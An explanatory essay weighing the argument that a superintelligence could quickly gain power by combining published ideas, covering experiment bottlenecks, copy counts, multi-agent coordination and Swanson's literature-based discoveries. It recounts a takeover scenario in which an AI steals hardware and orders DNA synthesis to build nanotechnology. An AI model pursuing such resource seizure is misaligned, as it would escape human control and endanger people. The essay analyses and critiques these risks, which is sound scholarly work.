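# Could a far more intelligent AI assemble powerful capabilities from known ideas faster than people can follow?

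## The argument, step by step

Superintelligence usually means an AI system that far exceeds the best human minds, and groups of them, at nearly all thinking tasks. Researchers have speculated about such systems since at least the 1960s. One argument about how they might suddenly gain power starts with the fact that human knowledge is spread across millions of papers, patents, manuals and computer programs, of which any one person reads only a tiny fraction. The argument holds that a superintelligence could combine ideas already in those sources to develop powerful capabilities with little new experimentation, before anyone understood what had happened.

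The argument gained new force in November 2026, when an AI model helped prove the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and Meta's head of AI responded by warning that superintelligence was arriving. The argument combines several claims, and a person can sensibly accept some and reject the rest.

### Terms

The argument uses a narrower meaning of intelligence than the everyday one, which includes education, wit and good sense. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, divide intelligence into two skills, prediction and steering. Prediction is working out what will happen, or what an observation will show. Steering is choosing actions that bring about a particular outcome. Even *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence*, a critical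 review of the book, approves of the division.

Prediction has a standard measure. The book's online supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, explains that developers have a model output probabilities and then reinforce it in proportion to the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. A model that gave 90% to what happened scores ln 0.9, about −0.11, while a model that gave it only 10% scores about −2.30. Steering has no equally tidy score, so the practical test is whether the intended outcome came about.

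A system's capability is the set of tasks it can complete, regardless of how it works internally. Capability depends on more than intelligence, since even the best chemist can make very little without chemicals or equipment.

Most of the AI systems now in dispute are language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. This training enables them to answer questions, write software and work through proofs. A developer turns a language model into an agent by letting it act over many steps, so that it runs code or searches the web, then uses the result to choose its next step. Compute is the computing power needed to train and run these systems. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems helping to build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones.

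A bottleneck is a step that limits the speed of the whole process no matter how fast the other steps become. *The Problem* (2024), MIRI's public statement of its position, gives the example of a car that is a hundred times faster. It would not make grocery shopping a hundred times faster, because the traffic and the time in the store would stay the same.

People use the word "superintelligence" loosely, which causes some of the public disagreement. According to Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today*, machines' great advantage is their speed of computation and memory, where human brains are especially weak. Elon Musk wrote on 22 November 2026 that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived", as Mint reported in *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’*. Under the stricter definition, a superintelligence has to be far ahead of humans at nearly everything, so quick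 calculation or one great proof is not enough.

### Five premises and a conclusion

Set out in order, the argument is this:

1. Thinking much better than human thinking is possible.
2. Much that is useful lies within reach of anyone who can join ideas already known.
3. Getting there takes few slow experiments, few enough that they do not set the pace.
4. Gains in capability help to produce further gains.
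5. People cannot check or understand the results in time.

Conclusion: a system much more intelligent than people could gain great power suddenly, and take people by surprise.

The philosopher Daniel Dewey argues that physics and the theory of computation set limits on any intelligent system, but that human brains, and societies of them, "are probably far from these limits" (reprinted in Conn, 2015, *The Superintelligence Control Problem*). This is the most modest form of the case for better thinking, because it claims only that such thinking could exist and gives no date or speed.

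If much better thinking is possible and people keep building AI, machines will eventually outthink them, whether in five years or two hundred. This argument alone gives no reason to expect a surprise.

A burst of inventions would also require the system to think well, find useful known ideas that no one had combined, and test its inventions without long waits. The system would not have to improve itself, though, and if people could follow its work, the result would just be a very productive decade of science. An intelligence explosion, meaning an AI-driven acceleration that packs years of AI progress into months or less, depends most on gains producing further gains. It also requires that experiments in AI research not be a bottleneck.

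A sudden and surprising gain in power requires nearly all five conditions. Better thinking, few slow experiments and human checking that can't keep up are essential, while the other two are less strictly necessary. If a single training run produced a system already far ahead of people, it could surprise them without any feedback into AI research. A mind good enough at original theory would also depend less on what others had written. But the published record is a large part of the reason to think that few new experiments would be needed, since other people have already run the old ones.

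Arguments with many premises are also less probable than they feel. If a reader gave each of the five premises an 80% chance and treated them as independent, the chance that all five are true would be about 33%. The premises are probably not independent, because a system that thinks better is likely to waste fewer experiments and its work will be harder to follow. The reader's combined estimate should therefore be above 33%, though it can't exceed 80%.

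### From Good to Bostrom

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind (quoted in Yudkowsky, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, 2013).

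Good argues from better thinking to runaway feedback in two sentences and doesn't mention experiments. His abstract opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so he did not mean the passage as an alarm. He also called the machine the last invention that people need ever make. Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* recalls his proviso that it be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The same essay follows the idea forward to Vernor Vinge, who predicted in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and who thought that the old ways of understanding human affairs would then stop working.

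The argument also needs a claim about experiments, which Yudkowsky supplied in his 2008 essay "That Alien Message". He wrote that a superintelligence hooked up to a webcam "would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis". A reader commenting at Understanding AI singled out this line as an exaggeration of what intelligence alone can achieve.

Yudkowsky's 2013 paper is more careful. In it, he treats Good's "unquestionably" as an open question about how much further a mind improves when it invests its improvements in itself, and he gives three possible answers: a fizzle, a steady economic acceleration and an explosion. His explosion scenario uses all five premises. An AI rewrites its own software, or buys or steals much more hardware. By the time those easy gains run out, it is intelligent enough to predict the structures of proteins. It emails DNA sequences to online laboratories, some of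 which deliver within 72 hours, and uses the resulting proteins to build molecular factories. Shortly afterwards, it has its own nanotechnology and much faster processors.

Those 72 hours are the only delay in the story with a stated length. The other steps are limited by how fast the AI can think, so the scenario is only as plausible as the premise about experiments. Yudkowsky warned that any such concrete story brings in many extra assumptions. AI has since overcome one of the scenario's hurdles, protein structure prediction, which MIRI lists among the tasks at which AI quickly overtook people. No molecular factories followed, but the systems that predicted protein structures were specialised tools with no plan to carry out, so this is only weak evidence against him.

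The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the argument to a general audience in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book, reports that Bostrom framed the rate at which intelligence grows as the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. Bostrom could not exclude a slow takeoff but took a fast or moderate one seriously, and he argued that one project might get far enough ahead of all others to achieve its goals on a global scale. He also borrowed a picture from Yudkowsky, in which the distance from the village idiot to Einstein is small compared with the distance from Einstein to a superintelligence. Brundage admired the book but thought it "hardly settles the issue" of a rapid explosion, which depends on how innovation works.

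### From Bostrom to the autumn of 2026

Proponents have gained new examples since Bostrom's book. Yudkowsky's essay *AGI ruin* (2022) begins its list of dangers with AlphaZero, a game-playing program that surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. AlphaZero is a fair example of how progress need not stop at the human level. But it gives little support to the premise about experiments, because a program can play a game of Go inside the computer with almost no time or expense, and a drug trial can't be run that way.

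The 2025 book argues from hardware speed. *End game?*, McLauchlan's (2025) review in the *New Zealand Listener*, summarises the argument as follows. Transistors switch billions of times a second and neurons fire a few hundred times at most, so a week for people is a century for the machine, which can also start millions of copies of itself. MIRI makes the point more strongly. It asks the reader to imagine, at the very least, a small nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at ten thousand times normal speed, and concludes that "every week, the ASI makes an additional two hundred years of scientific progress" (ASI means artificial superintelligence).

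Ten thousand weeks do come to about 192 years, but these are years of thinking, which turns into progress only if tests do not hold it up. MIRI concedes this a few lines later, saying that such a civilisation "cannot necessarily develop technology 10,000 times faster". It replies that smart thinkers find ways to shorten testing, as the designers of space probes do when they plan carefully and run cheap simulations so that they need fewer expensive trials. This reply restates the third premise and adds a reason for it.

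On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Two organisations certified the proof by computer a day later, as reported in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reprinted Yudkowsky's reaction that the methods should generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", which he took to include making AI better at making AI. This claim is narrower than Good's because it covers only work where a machine can quickly check whether an answer is right. It leaves open how much of science is like that.

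Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, went further on 22 November. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes his view that models are already intelligent enough to far outdo people at everything, but still lack "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation". He thought nearly every field could speed up "at a pace beyond what humans can understand or monitor". According to The News International's *'Superintelligence is arriving'*, he took AI research to be "much less intellectually demanding than solving the Riemann Hypothesis", and concluded that models would be able to automate all of it. To support his claim that progress could outpace human understanding, he cited the proof itself, which mathematicians had not yet fully digested.

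Wang, who runs one of the laboratories trying to build such an AI, comes close to stating the complete argument. The weak step is inferring how fast AI research could go from how difficult it is. AI research may well require less intellect than proving the Riemann Hypothesis, but researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments to run, and Wang himself lists experimentation among the things still missing.

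Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported his warning alongside an earlier statement by Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a founder of modern AI, that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act. It also reported renewed calls from members of Congress to ban superintelligence.

### What such a system would want

Much of this literature is about extinction, which also depends on what the system would be trying to do. Its goals make no difference to how able it could become, or how fast. A superintelligence that cured every disease in a month would confirm the five premises as well as one that seized every power station. Yudkowsky wrote in a 2013 footnote that whether an AI's rise to great power is good or bad "would depend strictly on the AI's goal system". Bostrom argued for a more general version, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can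 go with more or less any final goal.

The two questions are connected in one way. MIRI holds that solving problems over long stretches of time is essentially the same as pursuing a goal, and that a very capable system will therefore behave as though it had goals of some kind. There is a separate dispute over which goals those would be and whether developers could choose them.

### The main doubts

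The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted in Common Dreams, says "There is no risk superintelligence is coming" and sees the danger in the people who control the software. Other critics dispute particular premises of the argument.

Yoshua Bengio, another founder of modern AI, suggested in a 2015 remark that Brundage quotes that exponentially growing complexity might limit both machines and brains. He has since signed a public statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In *Scientific discovery as a training environment for Superintelligence*, the blogger shash42 writes that today's models are good at combining past knowledge but learn little from experiments, their own or other people's. Wolfram bases his argument in *Can AI Solve Science?* on what he calls computational irreducibility, the idea that for some systems the only way to know the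 outcome is to go through every step.

Brundage also cites two doubts about feedback. The economist Robin Hanson holds that "intelligence" is a name for being good at many separate mental tasks, so there is no one thing a single project could improve to get ahead of the rest of the world. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology strongly affects how fast it improves.

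A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The Problem* questions whether the change would be sudden. The commenter says AIs roughly as good as people at research and programming might exist for several years before far better ones do, and would already have changed the world by the time the better ones arrived.

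## Speed, numbers and quality of thought

Bostrom divided superintelligence into three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is a large number of lesser minds, organised so that together they far outperform any group that exists today. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and thinks much better, as people think better than chimpanzees. Speed and numbers follow fairly directly, because people can run software on faster machines and copy it. Quality is harder to predict, and Yudkowsky's claim that a superintelligence with a webcam would think of general relativity depends on quality.

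### Speed

Like the 2025 book, Bostrom compared neurons with processors. He put neurons at about 200 firings a second and processors at about 2 billion cycles a second (2 GHz). The second figure is ten million times the first, which makes it sound as if a machine could think that much faster.

But one thought takes many processor cycles. A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it does roughly two arithmetic operations for each of its parameters, the numbers that training sets. A model that uses 100 billion parameters therefore needs about 200 billion operations per token. A 2 GHz processor that did one operation per cycle would take about 100 seconds to produce one token. AI chips are much faster because they do many thousands of operations at once. The brain also makes up for its slow neurons by having tens of billions of them work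 in parallel.

Comparing finished work is fairer. Suppose a model writes 100 tokens a second, an ordinary speed for a commercial service. At about three quarters of a word per token, that is 4,500 words a minute. A person types perhaps 40 words a minute and reads about 240, so the model writes roughly 110 times as fast as a person types and 19 times as fast as a person reads. Its advantage in reading is much larger. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, notes that today's models can take in several books in seconds, while a person needs about seven hours to read one book of 100,000 words.

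The advantage shrinks again when the task is research, because models write a great deal to think. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) assume that a model writes 500,000 tokens, about four novels' worth of text, on a task that would take a human researcher an eight-hour day. At 100 tokens a second this takes 83 minutes, which makes the model about six times as fast as the researcher. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of about a factor of ten in either direction, so the model could be anywhere from 58 times as fast to somewhat slower than the person. Better chips and software will raise all these speeds, but they are still far below the ten thousand times of MIRI's nation of scientists.

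A speed superintelligence could do in weeks what a capable person could do in years of uninterrupted thought, such as reading an entire scientific literature or searching a huge program for flaws. But it could not have an idea that the person would never have had. Vinge made this point in 1993 by asking whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at very high speed, would produce any human insight. A fast mind would also spend most of its time waiting whenever it needed something from the slower outside world.

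### How many copies could run

The hardware that trains a model can afterwards run many copies of it. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, and generating a token takes about two. The computation used to train a model is therefore enough for it to generate about three times as much text as it was trained on, whatever the model's size.

Suppose training took three months and used 15 trillion tokens. In the next three months, the same machines could generate 45 trillion tokens, or nearly 6 million a second. That is enough for about 58,000 copies, each writing 100 tokens a second continuously. Real systems would support fewer copies, because chips work less efficiently when generating one token at a time than when training. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the number of copies in the millions for a model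 of human-level ability.

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone could generate about 10 trillion tokens a day on the hardware it uses to run its models. At 500,000 tokens for each researcher's day, that is equivalent to 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by up to a factor of ten either way. They therefore claim that one developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of "at least millions of top human researchers", compared with the thousands that the leading companies now employ.

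The estimate assumes that an AI system as good as an expert would need about as much computation as today's systems. If it needed a hundred times as much for a day's work, the central figure would fall to 200,000. The calculation also assumes that OpenAI uses all its capacity for research and none for customers. The figure of 500,000 tokens is an average over a benchmark's runs of up to eight hours, and a model can write that much without doing the job as well as a person would. Even so, 200,000 expert researchers would be far more than any AI company has.

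### Many agents on one problem

A million copies could easily do a million separate jobs. Putting them all on one problem is harder, because they have to coordinate. If any of *n* workers may need to talk to any other, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible channels between them. Six workers have 15 channels, twelve have 66, and ten thousand have about 50 million. In his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*, Fred Brooks warned that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

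*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models mathematically how an organisation's size affects output per worker. As the organisation grows, output per worker rises at first because the workers can divide up the job. Once those gains level off, the burden of coordination makes output per worker fall. More competent workers produce more at every size, but the best size stays the same. Only better coordination makes a larger organisation worthwhile. If this is right, making agents more intelligent does not by itself make it useful to have more of them.

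*Что будет после AGI* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reported the same concern in November 2026. It attributed to Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind the view that groups of agents already do better on some tasks but lose efficiency to coordination as they grow. The article was based on Genewein's essay *What comes after AGI?* (2026), published two days earlier. *From AGI to ASI*, which he wrote with thirteen colleagues, gives a fuller and more tentative account. Genewein and colleagues expect friction to grow with the size of a group on a fixed budget, but they call it an open question how much a group of identical models can gain from working together. Human groups do well partly because their members work in parallel and partly because they have different skills. Copies of one model can also work in parallel, but they may all have the same blind spots.

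Most experiments so far give reason for caution about adding more agents. Researchers at Google and MIT ran 180 controlled trials with models from three companies, according to The Decoder's *More AI agents isn't always better, new Google and MIT study finds*. On financial analysis, where agents could study sales, costs and market data separately, a team with a central coordinator did 81% better than a single agent. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, where each step changes the conditions for the next, every team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Once a single agent succeeded about 45% of the time, adding others brought little benefit or did harm.

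Some of the apparent benefit of teams of AI agents comes from using more compute. A Stanford group gave single agents and teams the same amount of compute on two tests of multi-step reasoning, and the single agent nearly always did as well or better. The researchers attribute this to the risk of losing information at each handover between agents, according to The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute*. Teams did better when the researchers badly corrupted the input text.

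Larger groups can also split into factions. In a game that NTT Research and Harvard used, each agent saw part of a national flag and the group had to agree on the country. Mreža's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?* reports that groups of 16 did best. Smaller groups had too little evidence, while larger ones divided into camps whose members kept confirming one another's guesses. According to destinationCRM's *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?*, the researchers also found that teams of different models beat teams built from one model, which is a problem for any forecast based on millions of identical copies. *Superminds Test* (2026) found that the whole society of agents on MoltBook, a social network for AI agents, failed to beat individual leading models on hard reasoning, mainly because most posts got no reply.

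These results may not apply to agents that have learned to work together. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that developers would stop relying on elaborate written instructions to make agents cooperate. OpenAI has since begun training some models alongside other agents, with tools for sending messages, as its researcher Noam Brown explains in Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*. In September 2026 the company announced that about 10,000 agents had solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow in an 88-hour run.

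That run shows that a very large group can do excellent work, but not how much the last nine thousand agents added. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), the futurist Ramez Naam considers a group whose output grows as the number of agents raised to some power. If the power is 0.5, doubling the output takes four times as many agents. At 0.2 it takes 32 times as many, and at 0.1, 1,024 times. Naam thinks the best evidence on large teams points to even weaker returns, with each tenfold increase in agents adding at most the same fixed amount to the difficulty of the problems they can solve. He accepts that more agents solve many problems sooner and admits that there is less data than he would like. Chan and colleagues, by contrast, use a model of AI research in which doubling the labour more than doubles the rate of progress.

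Copies of an AI do have advantages that no human organisation has. Genewein and colleagues point out that an AI chief executive could talk directly to every employee, which would remove many layers of management, and that identical systems can share what they learn by combining their parameter changes. A commenter on the LessWrong post doubts that this pooling would work so smoothly. Further training on one task slightly damages a model's performance on others, so nobody can yet merge a million copies that have each learned a different job into one that does all the jobs well.

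A collective superintelligence could greatly speed up any work that divides into independent pieces, such as testing a million candidate designs in simulation. It is much less certain that such a system could solve a problem in which each step depends on the one before.

### Quality

Yudkowsky argues that on a scale of intelligence that starts with mice, the village idiot and Einstein are close together, because all humans have brains of nearly the same design, while no amount of effort would let a chimpanzee do physics. He thinks the gap looks large to people only because they spend their lives among other people. If he is right, an AI that improved at a steady rate would seem stupid for years, then pass through the whole human range quickly and keep improving.

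The history of chess gives this picture mixed support. The program Mac Hack played in amateur tournaments in 1967, but no program beat the reigning world champion in a match until Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997. Thirty years seems long if the distance between amateur and champion is short. Yudkowsky's defenders can reply that the time depended on how hard people worked and how fast computers improved, and that programs kept improving past Kasparov's level. Still, the example shows that the human range can look short or long depending on what one measures.

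In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), Kaj Sotala attributes human expertise to two components, pattern recognition and mental simulation. Experience teaches experts to recognise familiar situations. An experienced firefighter, for example, recognises a typical garage fire and knows at once what to watch for and what to do. When a situation is unfamiliar, experts use mental simulation. A firefighter who has to lift someone from an awkward place imagines attaching the harness at different points and works out which would injure the person.

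An AI could improve on both. It could learn from far more cases than a person meets in a career, and simulate more possibilities and follow them further. Sotala cites a forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock as evidence that there is room for improvement. The best amateurs, whom Tetlock called superforecasters, were more accurate than professional intelligence analysts with access to classified information. Their predictions 300 days ahead were better than other participants' 100 days ahead. Since some people forecast much better than most with the same kind of brain, human performance is probably not at its limit.

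The same research shows that better thinking stops helping where there is no pattern to find. Experts improve only when they get clear feedback in a field with stable patterns. Weather forecasters and chess players improve, but stockbrokers and parole officers don't, and experts' long-range political forecasts were no better than those of newspaper readers.

The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, whom Sotala quotes, argues that intelligence itself is limited because prediction errors grow over time. Suppose the errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measurements a thousand times more precise would extend the useful forecast by only about twenty days, since a thousand is about ten doublings. Sotala accepts that such limits exist but sees no reason to think that people are close to them. Many useful tasks, such as designing a better battery, don't require predicting a chaotic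 system a month ahead.

Chess is one of the few settings where we can measure what superior skill is worth, because a player can give up a piece before the game starts. In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon won 5–1 against Komodo, one of the strongest chess programs, which began each of the six games without a knight. Developers later trained versions of another program, Leela Chess Zero, to play from behind, and these have beaten grandmasters in fast games while a knight down. A large advantage in skill can therefore make up for some substantial material disadvantages but not all, and it helps to have practised playing from behind. Chess also favours the stronger player unusually well, because both players see the whole board and know all the rules, and a program can play millions of practice games. A superintelligence starting with no money or laboratory would face less favourable conditions.

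### Whether "smarter" means anything

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argues in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence cannot be ranked on a single scale from mouse to Einstein and beyond, because it is a mixture of many abilities. A squirrel remembers where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do, and a calculator is far better than people at arithmetic. He also argues that every design involves trade-offs, so a general-purpose mind will lose to specialised ones at their own tasks. He expects AI to produce many strange new kinds of mind, but none that is better than people at everything.

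There is a mathematical way to put different minds on one scale. Genewein and colleagues use a score that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007, which averages an agent's performance over every task that a computer could simulate. The score of an agent *π* is

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) · *V*(*π*, *μ*),

where the sum runs over all tasks *μ*, *V* is how well the agent does at a task, and *K* is the length of the shortest program that describes the task. Simple tasks therefore count for more. This shows that a single scale is at least a coherent idea. However, nobody can compute the score exactly, it depends on the language in which one writes the programs, and most of the tasks are of no interest to anyone.

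A better reply to Kelly is that the argument only requires systems that are better than people at the tasks that bring power, such as research, engineering and persuasion. It doesn't require intelligence to fall on a single scale. Trade-offs also matter less for a system that can use tools, because a general model can use a calculator or a chess program when it needs one. Kelly is right that no single machine beats an average person at every physical task, but the industrial revolution happened without such a machine.

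Kelly's argument about unevenness is stronger. Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* describes AI's abilities as "spiky in different ways than ours", though it adds that people's remaining advantages tend to disappear almost as soon as anyone identifies them. While the unevenness lasts, a system could be far better at mathematics than any person and still fail at a project because it lacked one ordinary skill. Kelly also argues that thinking alone cannot replace experiments, an objection that would apply even to a mind better than people at everything.

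### People with tools

Another objection is that people extend their abilities with libraries, computers, universities and companies, and increasingly with AI. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote talk published by AI as Normal Technology, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan looks forward to a "co-superintelligence" of people and AI. On this view, a more capable AI makes people more capable too, so the gap between them need not become so large.

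Genewein and colleagues try to meet this objection in their definition of superintelligence. A system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and must do so in a tenth of the time or less. The experts may use any technology available in 2010, but nothing later. Without that cutoff, they could match any AI by building one themselves and letting it do the work. But with the cutoff, a system could pass the test and still be no better than a modern research team with its own AI.

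The paper also considers a stricter test, which a system passes only if a large group of people could add almost nothing to its work. If a system fails this test, people working with it would do better than the system alone on at least some tasks, but not necessarily faster. If a person had to read everything before the system could continue, a model that writes 4,500 words a minute would have to slow to about 240.

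## How new results come from combining known ideas

Nobody can read a whole branch of science. Wren (2004), in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, used a computer to analyze 12.9 million records from MEDLINE, the main index of medical and biological papers. If every record had a 250-word summary, one person reading 240 words a minute would need about 112 years of full-time work to read all the summaries once, and the index has grown a great deal since.

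The argument's second premise is that published work like this contains useful results that nobody has yet put together. Finding them would be recombination, which means making a new idea by joining existing ones. Some of these results certainly existed, because people have found them. It is much harder to say how many remain or how anyone would recognise them.

### The burden of knowledge

Experts often don't notice when two published findings fit together usefully. The economist Benjamin Jones gives a reason in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* (2008). People are born knowing nothing and learn at a limited rate, so as knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. Researchers can study for longer, which leaves them fewer years to invent things, or they can master a narrower field and rely on colleagues for the rest.

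Jones found signs of both in American patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. Among people who first appeared as inventors between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at first appearance rose by about eight months per decade. Inventors who worked alone became roughly 6% less likely each decade to change technical field between patents. The age figures are the least reliable, because Jones could find birth dates for only a quarter of the inventors he looked up, and they were not a random sample.

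He gives the microprocessor as an example. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn their design into a working chip. Federico Faggin knew how, and he may have been the only person in the world who did.

Jones also uses the burden of knowledge to explain why economic growth has not sped up even though there are far more researchers than before. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Against the burden of knowledge* disputes this, suggesting that badly designed scientific institutions may be wasting the extra money, or that new ideas may face growing barriers to becoming products. But the premise about known ideas depends only on the narrower claim that specialists miss things outside their fields, which the patent data support whatever the cause of slow growth.

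An AI model avoids much of this burden because every copy starts with everything the original learned, and developers can train a single model on both chip design and blood chemistry.

### Fish oil and magnesium

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago with no medical training, found a possible treatment for a disease by reading other people's papers. He coined the phrase "undiscovered public knowledge" for conclusions that follow from published findings nobody has yet put together. According to *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, he looked for such conclusions in pairs of research fields that had no articles in common and whose members were unaware of one another.

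The disease was Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold makes the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes close up. *EpiphaNet*, a paper about a later search tool, describes how he proceeded:

1. He searched the literature on Raynaud's (call it C) and found a few reports that patients had unusually thick blood and stiff red blood cells (B).
2. He then searched the literature on those properties of blood, leaving out titles that mentioned Raynaud's. It showed that fish oil in the diet (A) made blood thinner and red cells more flexible.
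3. A was therefore linked to B in one set of articles and B to C in another, but nobody had linked A to C. Swanson proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

Doctors soon tested the idea. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) describes a trial in which 32 patients took capsules of either fish oil or olive oil, and neither they nor the researchers knew who got which. Swanson quoted the researchers' early conclusion that fish oil "may improve tolerance to cold exposure and delay the onset of vasospasm" (the closing of the vessels). The full results showed a benefit only in patients whose Raynaud's did not come from another disease. This was a success for a hypothesis that came entirely from reading, but a trial of 32 people cannot show how well a treatment works in general.

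In his second well-known case, Swanson published eleven indirect connections between migraine and a lack of magnesium in 1988. This time a few people had already made the direct connection. Swanson (2011) recalls in *Literature-based Resurrection of Neglected Medical Discoveries* that a German doctor named Vosgerau had reported in 1973 that magnesium injections quickly ended migraine attacks in ten patients. Other researchers cited Vosgerau's article only twice in the next fifteen years. In the ten years after Swanson drew attention to it and two similar papers, the three received about 57 citations, and all but two of the citing articles also cited Swanson.

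Later trials of magnesium for preventing migraine gave mixed results. Doctors in Germany published two placebo-controlled trials in 1996. In one, with 81 patients, attacks became about 42% less frequent on magnesium and 16% less frequent on placebo. In the other, with 69 patients, magnesium did no better than placebo. Doctors now sometimes recommend magnesium as a modest treatment that helps some patients.

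### Too many connections

Swanson's papers started a field called literature-based discovery. According to *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow*, the field aims to find connections that specialists miss because each knows only part of the research. Software that searches millions of records has produced far fewer confirmed treatments than the hundreds that might have been expected, given that one man found a treatment by reading titles. Researchers spent decades testing new programs on Swanson's old cases. *Supervised Learning Based Hypothesis Generation from Biomedical Literature* describes a program that recovered three of his hypotheses from older records. *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery* reports another that ranked magnesium between first and fifth, depending on the settings. Recovering a known result is easier than making a discovery, because developers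 who know the right answer can adjust a program until it ranks that answer near the top.

The main difficulty is that indirect connections are so common. Wren's network contained 112,805 terms, such as genes, drugs and diseases, and 10.9 million pairs of terms that appeared together in at least one record. Those were only about 0.17% of all possible pairs, but a few terms connected to a vast number of others ("blood" appeared in 17.5% of the records), so almost any term was linked to most of the others through just one intermediate term. When Wren ranked candidates by how many connections they shared with a disease, fish oil came 1,025th for Raynaud's and magnesium 166th for migraine.

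Two sound links also don't guarantee a sound conclusion. If A and B have a correlation of 0.5, and so do B and C, the correlation between A and C could be anything from −0.5 to 1. A substance that improves one sign of a disease could therefore leave patients no better or make them worse. To judge whether an effect carries over from A to C, someone has to understand how it works and how large it is. Swanson wrote software to list the possible links, but he thought that recognising the plausible ones generally took "human expertise and judgment". Researchers have since begun to use language models for this step.

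A gap in the literature is also weak evidence of an undiscovered connection. Swanson paired 18 randomly chosen substances with 47 randomly chosen diseases. For 789 of the 846 pairs, his search found no article published between 1965 and 1987 that connected the two, probably because there was usually no connection to find.

### More combinations than anyone can test

*Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) proposes a model of economic growth in which researchers create new ideas by combining old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties. Each successful new idea can then be used in further combinations. Once people had the light bulb, for example, they could invent the desk lamp and the headlight.

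The economist Matt Clancy works through an example in his essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*. A society starts with 100 ideas, which form 4,950 pairs. If 1% of the pairs are good, testing them all yields 49 new ideas. The 149 ideas then form 6,076 untested pairs, which yield about 60 more. Growth is slow for the first few rounds, but the sixth round has 1.6 million new pairs to test, and the seventh has 153 million.

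Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) use a similar model to explain the Industrial Revolution. In their version, people combine or modify the goods around them, and although this process stays the same for 200,000 years, a very long period of slow change ends in a sudden takeoff. If they are right, a takeoff needs no change in how people think. However, many models can produce a curve that is flat for a long time and then steep, so the fit with history is weak evidence for this one.

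Weitzman's model also explains why the explosion doesn't continue. If each test costs $1 million, as Clancy supposes, the entire US GDP in 2020 ($21 trillion) would have paid for 21 million tests, enough for 1.6 million pairs but not for 153 million. Once there are more possible ideas than people can afford to test, the number of possible ideas no longer matters, and progress depends on how many of them people can afford to develop. Weitzman concluded that growth is ultimately limited less by our ability to generate new ideas than by our ability to process them into usable form.

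If this is right, a machine could make a large difference by reducing the resources needed to test ideas, or by being much better at choosing which ones to test. Producing more ideas would make little difference on its own, because people already have more than they can test.

### The best of many tries

Weitzman's model does not account for how good the new ideas are. The economist George Akerlof reportedly said that most combinations must be "like chicken ice cream". In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Charles Jones (2022) addresses this by giving each combination a random value and assuming that people use only the best one they have found.

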